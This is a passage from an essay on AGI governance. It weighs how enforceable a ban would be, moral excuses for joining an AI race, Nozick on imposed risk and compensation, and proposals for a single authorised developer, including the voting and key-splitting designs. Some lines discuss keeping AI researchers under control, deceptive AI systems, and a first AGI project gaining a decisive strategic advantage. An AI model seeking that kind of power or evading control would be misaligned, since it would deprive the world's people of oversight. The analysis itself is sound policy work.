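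The reply weakens as training needs fewer chips. On the assumptions used earlier, training GPT-5 took about 21,000 chips running for three months. If better methods cut the number of chips needed by two-thirds each year, 1,000 chips would be enough after 2.8 years, 100 after 4.9 years and 16 after 6.5 years. Scher and colleagues are already unsure whether inspectors could find a site with 1,000 chips.

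AGI may take much more compute than GPT-5. If it took a hundred times as much (an invented figure), a site with 1,000 chips could train it after about seven years. If the compute requirement fell faster, by a factor of six each year, the site could do so after a little over four. Finding the large sites would then no longer be enough. Governments would have to search ordinary offices and eventually people's homes, or accept that they would miss some developers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to do so even if they could.

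The proposed agreement would restrict research that makes training cheaper. Its members would ban some work on general-purpose AI, more efficient chips, and training spread across many sites. They could not fund, teach or publish banned research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors inside organisations the officials considered risky.

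If this slowed progress by half, inspectors could rely on checking large sites for twice as long. But it would mean monitoring people as well as buildings. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Monitoring these people would be far less intrusive than monitoring the public. However, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers using ordinary computers and a different approach might escape notice.

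The draft covers clusters of 16 H100s as well as very large sites. According to MIRI, a cluster of that size is about as big as one at a well-funded university laboratory. Anyone who accepts inspection only at large data centres would therefore have to reject part of the draft or accept a weaker ban.

Watching large sites may also fail sooner if existing models can do AI research. Inspectors would then have to check what people were using models for as well as whether anyone was training a new one, which would be more intrusive because it could involve reading users' requests. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence. METR's guess that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic makes that assessment less reassuring. It also strengthens Scher and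 colleagues' case for acting early, before such models become widely available.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. They suggest limiting officials' powers, making their work transparent and requiring several countries to share control. They also argue that unrestricted development is a greater threat to freedom, because ten people or fewer might control the first superintelligence. This comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and the ban is likely to work. If superintelligence is decades away, the public would live under surveillance long before receiving much benefit from it. If the ban failed, people could end up with both the surveillance and the superintelligence.

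## Whether the impossibility of prevention would permit anyone to build AGI

If the impossibility argument is right, somebody will eventually build AGI whatever the rules are. Some people conclude that a ban would be pointless. Others conclude that anyone is permitted to build AGI, since it is coming anyway, or even that good people ought to build it before bad people do.

Whether it is wrong to build AGI and whether a law should forbid it are questions that need separate arguments. Governments can't stop people from lying to their friends, and a law against it would be pointless, but such lies are still usually wrong. Someone could also believe that a careful group should build AGI first and still want a law that stops as many other groups as possible.

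### Whether a ban would be pointless

Even a ban that somebody eventually breaks may delay AGI and deter most of the people who would otherwise build it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick analyzed when the threat of punishment deters crime (Nozick, 1974). In simplified form, suppose offenders gain *G* if they escape capture, lose *L* if caught, and face a probability *p* of capture. The law is unlikely to deter them if *pL* is less than (1 − *p*)*G*, so for deterrence *p* has to be greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*).

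People who are sure they can build AGI seem hard to deter, because *G* may be enormous while *L* can't exceed everything they have. If they value AGI ten times as much as everything a court could take from them, the authorities need about a 91 per cent chance of catching them. People who doubt their chances are probably much easier to deter, because they gain nothing if their project fails. If they think it has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding, their expected gain is a fiftieth as large, and a 17 per cent chance of capture is enough. These numbers are invented to illustrate the difference.

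A ban also gives the state legal authority to act early. If the law required only that builders compensate their victims, a group whose AGI had not yet hurt anyone would owe nothing. Under a ban, the police could seize the chips while the model was still training.

A single violation would defeat the purpose of a ban if the first unauthorised AGI did all the harm the ban was meant to prevent, and did it about as soon as it would have without the ban. Even if AGI were certain to kill everyone whenever it arrived, a five-year delay would give eight billion people five more years of life. If AGI might turn out well, the delay would also deprive people of whatever good AGI would have done them, so even an effective ban might not be worth having.

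### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

People who expect a ban on AGI to fail may say they have no reason to hold back, because somebody else will build it anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 essay, later translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He imagined a scientist who wishes his country did no research on chemical weapons but takes a job doing it because somebody else would if he didn't. A contract killer or a police torturer could use the same excuse, and few people would accept it from them. Still, Glover thought that anyone who judges actions by their consequences, as he did, would find it hard to refute.

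Glover first separated this argument from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Suppose a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, a rule he called the principle of divisibility. By the same reasoning, if a thousand researchers together bring AGI forward by a year, each brings it forward by nearly nine hours for everyone on Earth.

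This doesn't answer a researcher whom the laboratory would immediately replace, because AGI would arrive just as early without them. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same doesn't help much either. The philosopher David Lyons argued that this question has to include all the relevant circumstances. It then becomes "What if everyone took such a job when somebody equally good would otherwise take it?", and the answer is again that nothing would change. Glover largely accepted this and gave up on the test.

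Glover thought side effects were a more promising reason to refuse the job. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work, which the other applicants may not care about doing. Refusing on principle may also influence colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of their life. But Glover conceded that side effects can also favour taking the job, for instance when an obscure scientist has a large family to feed and no other offers.

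### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams described a similar case in *Utilitarianism* (1973), a debate with his fellow philosopher J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor and he can't find work. His wife's job supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that if George refuses, the post will go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal than George would. The older chemist admits that he is helping George partly because this zeal alarms him.

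Utilitarians, who think the right act is the one with the best overall results, would tell George to accept the job. Williams doubted that this was the right answer, let alone the obvious one. He objected that utilitarianism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent others from doing as for what they do themselves. The keener man's plans would then determine what George should do with his life, even though opposing these weapons may be one of the commitments that make that life his own.

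Glover replied that people who protect their own integrity in this way usually leave others to suffer the consequences. He compared them to the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whom an angel is pulling out of a lake of fire with an onion. She kicks away the other sinners who try to hold on, and the onion breaks. Glover would say that we can admire George for being unable to take the job and still think he made the wrong choice. Williams's objection seems strongest as a defence of people who refuse to work on AGI, and it doesn't support those who agree to.

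George's excuse also depends on conditions that often don't hold. Suppose the laboratory will perfect a weapon in four years with the keen man, in six with George, or in ten if the post stays empty. If the keen man is certain to replace him, George delays the weapon by two years by accepting. But if the keen man takes the post only with probability *r*, and otherwise nobody does, the average wait after George refuses is 4*r* + 10(1 − *r*) years. This is less than six years only if *r* is greater than two-thirds. At a probability of one-half, the average wait is seven years, so George would bring the weapon a year sooner by accepting, even though somebody else might have taken the post.

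George might also speed up the work. If he proved to be the better chemist and finished in three years, the weapon would be ready sooner, even though someone else would certainly have taken the job if he had refused it. Or the keen man, having lost this post, might do weapons research at another laboratory. George would then have added a chemist to weapons research when he meant to keep one out.

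An independent AGI developer is usually in this last position. George keeps somebody else out by filling a vacancy, but founding a new AI company does not remove a rival, and it may make the existing companies hurry. The replaceability argument therefore works better for someone who takes a job at an existing laboratory than for someone who starts a new one.

Now suppose there is no keen man, only ten qualified chemists who all dislike the work. Each would accept the post if offered it, because each correctly predicts that one of the others would. The post is filled, though all ten would prefer to leave it empty and could do so if they trusted one another to refuse. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, sees a similar pattern among AI companies. In *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), he writes that even those that speak of the advantages of going slowly have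 felt forced to race. An agreement among reluctant developers would help them, but it would fail if even one capable developer was as keen as George's rival.

The claim that good people ought to build AGI first needs even more support. George can do good by working slowly, but someone trying to beat a reckless rival has to work quickly, perhaps too quickly to take the care that made them preferable. People are also poor judges of their own goodness. If ten groups race because each believes it is the safest, at least nine are wrong. And coming first achieves little if the reckless group builds its own AGI a year later, unless the winner can prevent that or make the second AGI harmless.

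### How the prediction can help make itself true

Glover thought people often underrate a kind of side effect he called a spiral. When investors lose confidence in a currency, they stop buying it, so its value falls and others lose confidence too. A small party that wins a few more votes may look more electable and attract more at the next election.

Predictions about AGI can work in the same way. Suppose ten laboratories could each build it. Two will each build if they expect at least one other laboratory to, a third needs to expect at least two others, a fourth needs to expect three, and so on up to the tenth, which will build only if it expects all nine others to. If they all expect restraint, nobody builds. If they all expect a race, all ten build, and their expectations prove correct. The laboratories have the same chips and the same knowledge in both cases.

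The belief that a ban must fail can also weaken the ban. Governments that expect it to fail have little reason to pay for inspectors or give up their own programmes. Goertzel and Pitt's forecast that governments would refuse to ban AGI could come true partly because governments believed it.

This doesn't show that the forecast is false. If one of the ten laboratories would build AGI whatever the others did, it could start the spiral even if everyone else had expected restraint. A frightening prediction can also turn out false because it leads governments to act. Glover admitted that it is very hard to tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will grow. But developers who use the race as an excuse for joining it should consider that they may be helping to create it.

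Joining may also be unfair to those who held back. In Glover's view, someone who stops helping to push a car uphill is unfair to the others because they have to push harder, while someone who doesn't vote adds nothing to anyone else's work. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of class notes on his essay, points out that people who care about fairness may object even when nobody's burden grows. A developer who builds AGI while others observe a ban acts unfairly on either view, because the others gave up profit for safety they then lose.

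### Freedom of inquiry and risk to others

A developer might reply that none of this matters, because people have a right to build AGI and don't need an excuse to exercise that right. In free countries, scientists may generally study what they like and publish what they find. This freedom makes sense because nobody knows in advance which research will prove valuable, and because officials who can forbid dangerous research can also forbid research that embarrasses them.

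These reasons justify reading, thinking, criticising and most publishing much better than they justify running a machine that might kill people. A chemist may study nerve gas but has no right to make it at home. Study and production are harder to separate in AI, because developers learn how a model behaves by training it, and publishing the weights gives other people the working system as well as information about it. Still, a ban on very large training runs would leave researchers free to publish most of their ideas. The part of MIRI's draft that forbids teaching or publishing certain research would restrict inquiry much more directly and would need a stronger justification.

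This freedom has to be weighed against the wrong of exposing people to a grave risk without their agreement. Almost everything people do puts others at some risk, so the objection can't be to all risk. Nozick found it hard to say how probable a harm must be before risking it violates somebody's rights, and he thought no theory of natural rights had yet provided a threshold. Expected harm gives a rough guide. If an AGI project had a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, its expected toll would be about 800,000 deaths, although each person's own risk would be similar to an American's risk of dying on the roads in a year.

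People tolerate the risk of traffic partly because they impose it on one another. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* reports that the legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested people would agree to a system like this, in which each person accepts ordinary risks from others in return for the freedom to impose them. AGI doesn't fit this bargain well, because a few developers impose the risk on billions of people who will never train a model, though those people might share in the benefits.

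Several small risks can also add up to a large one, just as many attempts to build AGI, each unlikely to succeed, can make it likely that one will. Nozick thought people could be entitled to forbid a group of risky acts taken together, even when no single act was dangerous enough to forbid. He couldn't see who, without a state, would have the right to choose which acts could continue. A similar question arises about the authority of whoever prohibits AGI.

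### Nozick's independents and the problem of compensation

Nozick considered a society without a government, in which most people pay the same private agency to protect them. A few independents refuse to join and punish anyone they think has wronged them. Some judge guilt by unreliable methods, such as reading tea leaves, and may punish the innocent. Nozick argued that anyone may stop such a person in self-defence, even one who acts only once in ten years.

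Nozick added that people who forbid an action because it *might* cause harm must compensate anyone whom the ban puts at a special disadvantage. If the law forbids an epileptic to drive, he might never have had an accident, and life without a car can be hard, so the people made safer by the ban should help to pay for his taxis. But Nozick thought nobody owes compensation to a man for stopping him from playing Russian roulette on others, or to a manufacturer for banning a dangerous process when other profitable ones are available.

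By this standard, a company forbidden to build AGI has a weak claim to compensation, because it can still sell ordinary software. A university that had to give up the small cluster it used for medical research would have a stronger claim. As Nozick recognised, much depends on how one describes the prohibited action. Building AGI is unusual, but it is also a way of earning a living, which almost everyone does. His principle could require more compensation once an authorised body had AGI. He held that an agency with a monopoly on force must extend its protection to the independents it had disarmed. By analogy, whoever forbade others to build AGI might owe them a share of the benefits of AGI.

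Compensation could also go from the developer to everyone at risk. Nozick considered allowing a risky action if the person responsible pays those who are actually harmed. This would not work for a risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. He suggested that people could sell, while alive, the right to any payment due on their deaths, but no company would buy a claim that falls due only when both it and its debtor have ceased to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* interprets him as holding that nobody may cross another person's boundary without consent where due compensation is impossible, as with killing.

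The remaining possibility is to pay everyone in advance for bearing the risk. If people would accept a 1 per cent risk of death for $10,000 each, paying eight billion people would cost $80 trillion, well over half of what the world produces in a year. If the risk were one in 10,000 and people would accept $100 each, the total would be $800 billion, which a group of very large companies might conceivably raise. But nobody knows the real probability, some people would refuse at any price, and neither children nor people not yet born could give meaningful consent.

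Developers may answer that AGI would compensate people for the risk with better medicine and greater wealth. But people would receive these benefits only if the project went well, and then there would be less harm to compensate for. A dying patient might still gladly accept the risk, while a healthy twenty-year-old might not, and the developer would be choosing for both.

Developers could also use the impossibility argument to deny that they owe compensation. Nozick defined full compensation as leaving people no worse off than if the action hadn't happened. He raised but set aside the question of what to do when their position would have worsened the next day anyway. If another group was about to build an equally dangerous AGI, a developer could claim that it had made nobody worse off and so owed nothing. The other group could claim the same, and then neither would be answerable for the risk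 they had together imposed on the whole world. It seems better to hold both responsible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that allowing people to violate rights if they compensate the victims fits badly with Nozick's claim that individuals are inviolable, and Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that his defence of the state fails at every step. The case for stopping a dangerous developer doesn't depend on that defence, because people may protect themselves from a grave threat whether or not Nozick was right. But the same reasoning applies to a licensed developer. Aguirre complains that the leading companies behave as if they had a mandate from everyone else, and argues that humanity should decide together whether to build AGI. A government that licensed one group to build it would also expose billions of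 people in other countries to a risk they had not accepted.

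## The case for a single authorised developer

Supporters of a single authorised developer can admit that building AGI would expose billions of people to a risk they had not accepted. Those who expect somebody to build it anyway argue that one developer without rivals would create less risk than several racing each other. The argument is easier to judge once supporters specify the kind of monopoly they mean, because a good reason for one kind is often a poor reason for another.

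### Three questions about exclusive control

A company might gain a monopoly on AGI development by outpacing its rivals or buying them, without the help of any law. A state could also take control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a US government project based on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of materials and services. If the project took most of the resources that frontier training requires, nobody else could train frontier models, even if it were legal. The monopoly could also belong to a coalition of states or to a world body, as the Baruch Plan proposed for atomic energy.

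Exclusive control could cover only building AGI, or using it as well. A developer with the exclusive right to build AGI could still sell access to everyone. If it also had the exclusive right to use AGI, everyone else would depend on its goodwill for medicines, inventions and whatever else AGI produced. A licensing authority might build nothing itself, but if it issued only one licence, it would give the licensee a monopoly.

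The monopoly on building AGI could last for a fixed number of years, until researchers had made AGI safe, or indefinitely. A short monopoly is the easiest to justify, but it might be hard to keep short, because a developer that gained a decisive strategic advantage in that time could refuse to give up the monopoly.

### Time for safety work

A developer with a three-month lead can spend at most three months on extra testing before a rival catches up. If several rivals are close behind, even a cautious developer has little time for this testing. A developer with no rivals could pause development for as long as it needed.

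*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes how a monopolist might proceed. It would first try to build systems that were no more capable than existing ones but provably safe. If this worked, it would slowly make them more capable, stopping to wait for new research whenever it couldn't prove a system safe. Safer designs would probably do less or cost more than unsafe ones, a disadvantage called a "safety tax". Unsafe systems would therefore win customers in a competitive market, but a monopolist could accept the disadvantage and stay in business.

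The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related argument in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He is concerned about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that AGI soon leads to superintelligence. He thinks the ability to pause for even a few months during this period could be hugely valuable.

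His reason is that far more labour will be available for safety work once AI systems can do research. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a thousand people work on safety today and AI systems later do the work of 100,000 more. In a three-month pause at that point, the AI systems would do 25,000 researcher-years of work, as much as the thousand people would do in 25 years. That work would be of little use if the AI systems were incompetent or deceptive. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the same note, includes MacAskill's reply that AI researchers of roughly human ability could probably be kept under control or paid.

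MacAskill therefore wants the authorised project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, a proposal many supporters of a ban would reject. AGI would then arrive sooner, but the project would be far enough ahead to stop and start when it chose.

A monopoly could also slow safety work. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress, and suggest that their single facility could become a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction. MacAskill fears that a bureaucratic project might fall behind its competitors or lose control of its AI through incompetence.

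The argument also depends on enforcement. *Taking control* (2023) relies on a worldwide cap on training compute to free the authorised project from a race. If some developers evaded the cap, the project might rush to beat rivals whose progress it couldn't see. If the monopoly covered only friendly countries, the project would still be racing against developers everywhere else.

### One set of weights to guard

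A developer keeps exclusive control of an AGI only if nobody steals its weights. To take invented figures, suppose each of five developers had a 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With a single developer and the same security, it would be 10 per cent. Spies would all target that one developer, but the public would still be safer unless this raised the risk above 41 per cent.

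A single project could also take precautions that competing companies avoid. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by researchers at RAND, a research institute. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a determined state. Stopping a state might require staff to work in windowless rooms without their own phones, accept intrusive vetting and ask permission to travel. These measures would slow research and drive away recruits, so Belfield expects companies to adopt them only if their competitors must do the same.

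Hausenloy and colleagues propose isolating their facility from the internet, dividing the scientists into separate groups and threatening anyone who leaks secrets with prison. They cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that this can work, because about 130,000 people worked on it while its purpose stayed secret. But it stayed secret mainly from the public, since Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed information to the Soviet Union. Bostrom thinks Soviet scientists would still have built a bomb within another year or two without that information.

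The security argument for a monopoly is strongest if the monopoly keeps AGI to itself. If it sells access to millions of customers, it probably has to run copies in many data centres. Belfield considers sending the weights to supervised, licensed organisations in each member country. That would spread the benefits more widely, but it would also create more places from which the weights could be stolen.

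### The unilateralist's curse

Having fewer developers reduces the chance that a well-intentioned one makes a terrible mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several laboratories could each release a powerful AI system, and each honestly tries to judge whether the release would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate the value of release and others will underestimate it. Only one laboratory has to decide in favour, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic one. The more laboratories there are, the more the most optimistic one is likely to overestimate.

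Something similar happened in Australia in 1859. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits, and Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, decided that a few would do little harm. He imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the mathematical version, the release has a true value *V*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each laboratory's estimate is *V* plus a random error. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no greater than *x*, the probability that a given laboratory wrongly approves a harmful release is

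*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*).

If *N* laboratories each have a probability *p* of wrongly approving a system, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly approves it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the same formula as for many attempts to build AGI.

Bostrom and colleagues work through a case in which no laboratory is greedy or biased, but each makes errors in estimating the value of a release. The true value is −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One laboratory acting alone would wrongly approve the release about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one laboratory does so rises to about 50 per cent with four laboratories and about 82 per cent with ten.

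Greed would make a release more likely. If each laboratory also expected a private gain worth 0.5 on the same scale, its chance of going ahead would rise from 16 to 31 per cent. With five laboratories, the chance of a release would rise from 58 to 84 per cent.

A monopoly removes the risk that comes from having many developers, but its leader can still be wrong 16 per cent of the time. If five laboratories decided by majority vote, at least three would have to err together, which would happen about 3 per cent of the time. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a better argument for joint decisions than for a single developer, and it supports a monopoly most strongly if several people with independent judgement control it.

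Too many vetoes cause the opposite problem. If the release were in fact worth +1 and any one of five members could block it, the chance of at least one wrongly doing so would again be 58 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the UN Security Council's permanent members as an example.

The paper also shows that laboratories could correct for the curse without any authority over them. Each could ask what it should believe if it were the most optimistic of the group. In one version of the model, a laboratory should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two laboratories, and above 1 when there are four. This works if every laboratory knows roughly how many others there are and applies the same caution, but a company that expects to profit has a reason to be less cautious.

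The laboratories' errors, like their attempts to build AGI, would not really be independent, and neither a monopoly nor a vote would help much against a mistake they all shared. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also raises a historical objection, pointing out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that past experience does not clearly support discouraging people from acting alone. But most past mistakes left somebody able to correct them, so a good record for lone innovators is weak evidence about releasing an AGI that nobody could recall.

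### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The unilateralist's curse concerns people who mean well. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers what would happen if a technology gave enormous destructive power to everyone, including people who mean harm. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

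Bostrom illustrates what a black ball might be like by imagining that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments might ban nuclear physics, but students would wonder why, and some would work it out. Somebody would eventually publish the secret, perhaps to prove that the ban was pointless. Destroying all glass would take years. Meanwhile, a few people would use the method out of hatred, for extortion or from curiosity, and many cities would be destroyed. Bostrom thinks people were lucky that real nuclear weapons are much harder to make.

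His hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing very serious crimes, states have no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over ten years.

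Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability, one of which is easily made nuclear weapons. A single developer would help with some kinds more than others.

| Kind of vulnerability | Bostrom's example | What a single AGI developer might change |
|---|---|---|
| A few malicious people can cause mass destruction | Nuclear weapons made from glass and a battery | Keeps the system away from them |
| Powerful actors gain by doing something devastating | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Removes the race, if no rival remains |
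| Many people each gain by doing slight damage | Much worse global warming | Can refuse harmful uses, if everyone depends on its system |
| A technology has a hidden danger that nobody foresees | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Has more time to look, but may still miss it |

The case for a monopoly is strongest when the risk comes from malicious users. If one person in a million would misuse a system that could destroy a city, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone. The same uncertainty suggests that halving the number of people with access to a dangerous AGI would reduce the risk only slightly, while cutting it from millions to a handful could reduce the risk a great deal.

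The hypothesis does not directly imply that there should be a single developer. Bostrom concludes that protecting the world against every possible black ball would take extremely effective policing and strong global governance. A monopoly on AGI would not by itself provide either. He also discusses narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers would not need their own machines. An AGI developer could similarly sell its system's services without releasing the weights, but several well-guarded developers could do this as well as one.

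Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A reader's response to *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, quotes his view that the hypothesis supports surveillance and global governance roughly in proportion to its probability. Even someone who thought the hypothesis fairly likely would have to ask whether AGI is a "black ball", a technology that destroys civilisation by default, or a means of defence against one. If AGI helps defenders more than attackers, keeping it from most of the world could leave people less safe.

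### Three designs for a monopoly

Hausenloy and colleagues propose MAGIC, a global consortium with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Belfield explores a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. MacAskill models his project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argues that Intelsat is a better comparison than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes rather than military or scientific ones.

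| | Hausenloy and colleagues | Belfield | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the monopoly | A world body open to every country | The United States, with allies and companies | Nine founding countries, led by the United States |
| What others may not do | Train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Buy the newest chips, once the partnership has exclusive access | Train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without approval |
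| How long it lasts | No fixed end | No fixed end | Until new terms replace it, within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner |

MacAskill's compute limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. MAGIC's limit was strict even in 2023, since GPT-4 had taken about 20 times as much compute. No model for which Epoch AI has published a compute estimate exceeds MacAskill's limit. Members of his proposed project would agree to stop frontier training outside it, but under his draft treaty they could still get permission for runs above the limit if inspectors confirmed that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The project could change the limit as methods improved.

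The proposals also differ in how they would exclude other developers. Hausenloy and colleagues would require cloud companies to block large training runs and would deny advanced chips to countries that refused to join. They do not examine whether governments would agree to any of this. Instead of a ban, Belfield proposes that chipmakers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. Private developers would either join or use older chips. The partnership would begin with a pilot and grow only if the pilot succeeded.

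MacAskill adds rewards for countries outside the project. Those that stayed below the limit and attacked no member would be "in good standing". They could buy access to the project's models, trade in AI products and receive part of the profits, and the members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Outside countries not in good standing would be shut out of AI-related trade. His proposed founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He chose them because they already share intelligence or because the chip industry depends on them, and he admits the arrangement is unjust to most of the world. China could join later, but he assumes the United States would not accept it as a founder.

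Belfield defends concentration by arguing that frontier AI development is already concentrated. He expected the cost of a frontier data centre to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, which only a few companies and governments could pay. He therefore argues that a partnership would reduce the number of Western frontier projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", rather than from thousands to one. He ranks the partnership above both a private and a purely national project for safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse, but last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to a debate.

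### Restraining the leading member

An alliance restrains its strongest member only if the others can do something when it breaks the rules. In Belfield's partnership, the US government would probably make the decisions after consulting its allies, who could object or leave. Leaving would be a serious threat while the project needed Dutch chip-making machines or Japanese money, but much less of one once the United States had an AGI that could replace those contributions.

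MacAskill tries to give the other founders a power that would last beyond that point. Half the computers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that could disable the data centres, so any of them could respond if the US government seized the project. But if each leader had a 2 per cent chance of using a switch by mistake in a given year, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown would be about 17 per cent. This would again be the unilateralist's curse, in its blocking form. MacAskill suspects that the US government would refuse the arrangement. A milder version in Forethought's newsletter lets each founder destroy only the chips it owns.

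The founders would also divide control of the encrypted weights, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. One method is Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a number in the equation of a curve. In the simplest case, the curve is a straight line and the secret is the height at which it crosses the vertical axis. Each person receives one point on the line. Two people can draw the line and read off the secret, but one person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require six founders out of nine, the designers would use a curve that takes six points to determine:

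*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵,

where *s* is the secret key and the other coefficients are random. Even five founders together would learn nothing about *s*. Six could unlock the weights without the United States.

Split keys protect stored weights better than weights in use. A computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and half the project's computers would be in the United States. A government that seized a data centre while the model was running might be able to copy the weights without anyone else's key.

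### How the votes would work

MacAskill ties votes to shares in the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and countries in good standing 10 per cent. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide those alone, and nothing could pass without its support. *Forethought series*, an overview of the plan, presents this as deliberate, with the United States running the project day to day and the others influencing only a small number of decisions.

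Those major decisions include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights and what limits to put on its aims. MacAskill's main proposal requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty in his appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes.

The difference matters because companies can buy shares but cannot vote. If votes count as a proportion of the shares that can vote, every share a company buys increases the weight of the American vote.

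| Who buys the last 23 per cent | Shares that can vote | US share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of it | 100 | 52 ÷ 100 = 52.0% |
| Countries and companies buy half each | 88.5 | 52 ÷ 88.5 = 58.8% |
| Companies buy all of it | 77 | 52 ÷ 77 = 67.5% |

If companies bought at least 22 of the 23 points, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself. It would still need the consent of five other founders under the main proposal, but the draft treaty would let the United States act alone. It could choose the company that builds the AGI, release the weights, declare a country no longer in good standing and amend the treaty.

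The United States could reach two-thirds of the votes sooner. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so the 10 per cent set aside for countries in good standing may carry no votes when those countries are not members. In that case, the United States would hold two-thirds of the votes once companies had bought 12 points, and 52 of 67 votes, or about 78 per cent, if they bought all 23.

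The drafters could fix this by writing the founders' consent into the treaty, or by measuring the two-thirds against all shares, including those without votes. The American share would then stay at 52 per cent whoever invested. MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong and published them to invite criticism. But this flaw matters, because companies are likely buyers (he invites them to join partly to raise more money) and the voting rules are meant to stop one country controlling superintelligence.

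He has also become less sure that an international project is desirable at all. He explains in Forethought's newsletter that he now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment.

### The first AGI project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might come to govern the world without intending to. The argument assumes that developers can make AGI pursue the aims they choose. The project's leaders would then have to choose those aims, and the obvious choice is to give their own governing board the last word. The board would control the AGI and, through it, the more powerful systems the AGI built.

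If a large intelligence explosion followed, the project would soon have superintelligence and might gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone could stop it. The project might be able to automate almost the entire economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. It could choose to share its power, but no one could force it to.

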